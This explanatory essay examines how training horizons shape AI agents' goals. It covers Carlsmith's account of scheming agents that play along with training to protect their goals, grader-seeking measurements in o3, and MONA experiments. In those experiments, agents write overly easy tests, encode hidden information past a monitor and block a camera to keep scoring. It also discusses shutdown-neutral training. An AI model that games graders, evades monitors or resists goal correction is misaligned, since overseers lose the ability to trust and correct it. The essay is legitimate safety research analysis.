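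The tidying test shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behavior. Its policies had only one adjustable number, so the results don't show how often longer-sighted behavior arises in large systems. Developers may also create an outer loop without meaning to. If they train a shop agent in eight-hour episodes but keep whichever version has the healthiest shop after a month, they are selecting for performance over a month. Carlsmith notes that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than the training updates.

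A trainer can also reward an action for its expected consequences. If the agent renews a security certificate today, a reviewer can immediately reward it for preventing an outage in two months. Nothing that happens in two months affects the reward, yet the agent gets more reward if it acts with the later date in mind. Carlsmith points out that developers already do something similar when they train models to be harmless. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for a decade.

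### Traits that spread without earning reward

The second premise is true only in a loose sense, because training also spreads traits that merely accompany what earns reward. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each possible output by a factor $w$ whose average is 1, and let $s$ measure how strongly an output shows some trait. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar s = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s).$$

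This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if it correlates with whatever the update favors, even if the reward function doesn't include it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on small language models. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and the researchers constructed a trait that was correlated with quality but absent from the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same.

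The experiment did not involve time horizons, but the same could happen with them. In training with eight-hour episodes, a habit of thinking about next month might spread because it tends to go with careful work, or a habit of ignoring next month might spread because it goes with speed. Episode length does not determine which correlation is stronger.

### Goals that extend beyond the episode

The main objection to the argument for indifference is that training can fail to push a model to care about later outcomes without pushing it to be indifferent to them. Carlsmith uses the term "beyond-episode goal" for a goal that concerns consequences after the incentivized episode. A model with five minutes to solve a math problem might learn the goal "solve the problem", which sets no limit on when a solution has value.

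Three hypothetical agents are trained in eight-hour episodes. The first wants the shop to be up today, the second wants it to be up forever, and the third wants a high score. A certificate will expire in 60 days, and renewing it takes the shop down for ten minutes.

| Situation | Wants uptime today | Wants uptime forever | Wants a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server crashes | Restarts it | Restarts it | Restarts it |
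| The certificate will expire in 60 days | Leaves it | Renews it | Leaves it |
| The same, and the agent expects training to change its goal if it renews | Leaves it | May leave it for now | Leaves it |
| The same, after training and with no score | Leaves it | Renews it | Unclear |

If every episode contains only crashes, all three agents earn the same training reward. The certificate distinguishes the second agent from the others, unless that agent understands how training works. It may then do what earns reward so that training doesn't change its goal, and act on the goal later. Carlsmith uses the word "scheming" only for cases where an agent performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs.

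Playing along with training may not protect an agent's goals. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, strengthening whatever leads to better stacking. The altruist might come out loving well-stacked bricks and caring less about charity. If training similarly changes an agent's goals as it improves its skills, performing well does not protect those goals, and the agent has less reason to play along.

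Carlsmith describes several ways an agent could acquire a beyond-episode goal. The goal might arise before the agent knows it is in training, or later, as its goals continue to develop. Training might also lengthen the horizon of an existing goal because an agent that plays along gets more reward. This last route is difficult because training changes a network in small steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Extending a goal's horizon from a day to a day and a minute, for example, gives an agent little new reason to play along. Carlsmith doubts that training could lengthen the horizon through such steps but does not rule it out.

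### Would training remove such goals?

One reply is that long-run goals waste effort. In an eight-hour episode, an agent that spends ten minutes on a renewal loses about 2% of its reward, so updates will favor agents that skip it. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem but instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it some day, and so gets no credit.

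This pressure exists only where the two goals conflict. If one episode in 100 involves an expiring certificate, the average loss falls to 0.02%, which may be too small to matter next to the noise in training. Trainers can increase the pressure by offering the agent chances to trade reward now for a better outcome later, and updating against agents that accept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method as long as the agent does not yet understand that it is in training. Once it understands this, it can decline the trade for strategic reasons.

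Another problem is that the shop's owner wants the certificate renewed. Pressure against wasted effort removes necessary maintenance like this along with unwanted plans for next year.

Another reply relies on the assumption that training tends to find simple goals. Simplicity may favor the longer horizon, because "keep the shop up" is a simpler goal than "keep the shop up until five o'clock". An agent may also measure time in tokens or keystrokes instead of hours, so a learned limit of 100 keystrokes could last a minute in training and a week in a real shop. However, some simple goals aren't about the future. An agent that only wants its answers to be honest need not care what happens after it gives them.

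Simplicity therefore doesn't settle the question. It also gives little reason to expect longer episodes to produce longer-range goals, since Carlsmith sees no clear sense in which "five minutes" is simpler than "a month". Carlsmith still thinks month-long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give an agent more practice in thinking about distant consequences. This is a plausible guess, though Carlsmith says it is partly a hazy intuition.

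### Agents that aim at the grader

The third agent in the table, which wants a high score, is the best studied. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers completing the task.

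In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty caused the large change. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, although the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

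The effect is not universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

Højmark and colleagues argue that training may favor an interest in the grader because following the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking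 as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

These studies examine whose preferences a model follows, not how far ahead it looks. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, perhaps a very distant one. Their measurements don't distinguish between these two kinds of model. Once nobody scores the shop, the first kind might neglect it, while the second might start pursuing its other aim.

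The theory of varied training suggests that if tasks end at many different times, an agent might learn to do well on all of them by working out when scoring stops and planning up to that point. Its horizon would then be a day in one task and a month in another. Højmark's method could test this. One copy of a model would learn that the grader inspects the shop tonight, and the other that the inspection is in a month. If only the second copy renews the certificate, the model's horizon depends on what it believes about the grader.

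### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Some researchers want a short training horizon as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with reward hacks that take several steps, such as first weakening a test and then passing it. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximize only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

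where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent gains nothing from setting up a later reward, so all of its foresight has to come from the overseer.

In the patch-or-repair example, an overseer who understands the repair's benefit can give it enough extra approval to outweigh the 1 point that patching earns now. An agent with a one-step horizon will then start even the 1,000-step repair, which an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 rejects. At γ = 0, Pitis's formula sets an action's reward to its full long-run utility, which the overseer has to estimate here.

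Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
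- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarized an application without stating the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, without triggering a monitor. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information.
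- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent did not.

The researchers also varied the horizon gradually in the box task. A longer horizon made the hack more likely. When they added noise to the overseer's judgments, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack, but a designer would have to find that horizon.

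The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the hidden signals about nationality returned. So if a shop owner waited a year to see which repairs paid off, then fed the results back into training to improve the approval scores, this would bring back some of the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

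MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. It also changes only what the agent gains from training, which does not by itself determine what the agent wants. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers gave it. A beyond-episode goal could likewise survive MONA if it never conflicted with the overseer's approval.

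### Planning ahead without trying to last longer

An agent might resist shutdown because a longer run offers more reward, so another approach lets the agent plan ahead but tries to remove any preference about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who build on a proposal by Thornley. They train agents to be neutral, meaning equally likely to bring about each available run length, while still doing the task as well as possible for any given length.

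The DReST reward function reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version, the first run of each length is worth 1 point, and each repeat is worth 0.9 times as much as the previous run of that length. An agent that chooses the long run ten times earns 6.5 points, while one that chooses the long and short runs five times each earns 8.2. In small grid worlds, the trained agents were close to optimal in both neutrality and usefulness.

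Neutrality about how long a run lasts differs from a short horizon. In a run that will last a year, a neutral agent can prepare for a problem a year away, but it has no reason to make the run last that long. This is a drawback for an owner who wants uninterrupted service. A perfectly neutral agent that could choose between stopping today and stopping next year would stop today half the time, so the owner has to keep that choice. The designer must also define the length of a run by when the agent shuts down. If the run ended when the shop failed, the agent would be neutral about destroying the shop. Grid worlds are too simple to show whether language models would learn neutrality or keep it in new situations.

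### Too short-sighted or too far-sighted

An owner can get an agent that neglects the long run, or one that pursues long-run aims nobody specified. The first agent leaves the certificate alone because training never rewarded renewal. The second may renew it and do everything else the owner asks, while also acquiring money or access to use for something else later. The second agent can look better in training because the owner hoped to see it plan ahead.

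The argument for short horizons is that the first failure is usually easier to detect. Carlsmith notes that an agent that cares only about reward within the episode has no reason to hide its faults for the sake of a later opportunity. Researchers can put it in an episode where bad behavior earns reward and see what it does. But a short horizon does not make an agent harmless. If its episodes last a month, it has an incentive to take control of the scoring process whenever doing so would increase its reward within the month.

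Short-horizon agents can also contribute to long projects. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate approval suggests one step at a time. If the person can recognize good steps, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead towards the goal, even if the person couldn't have thought of them. Carlsmith argues that much AI safety research could work this way, since finding bugs and running short experiments don't require an agent with long-term goals.

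The drawback is that a MONA agent learns only what its overseer can appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it. For this reason, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct. Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure toward longer horizons, because companies want AI systems that maximize next year's profit.

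In the shop, an overseer who cares about the next ten years could approve each renewal and repair, so the agent would need no long-run goal of its own. After training, it might continue the maintenance that had earned approval. But if a new kind of fault developed slowly, the agent would not have learned how to fix it or any reason to try.
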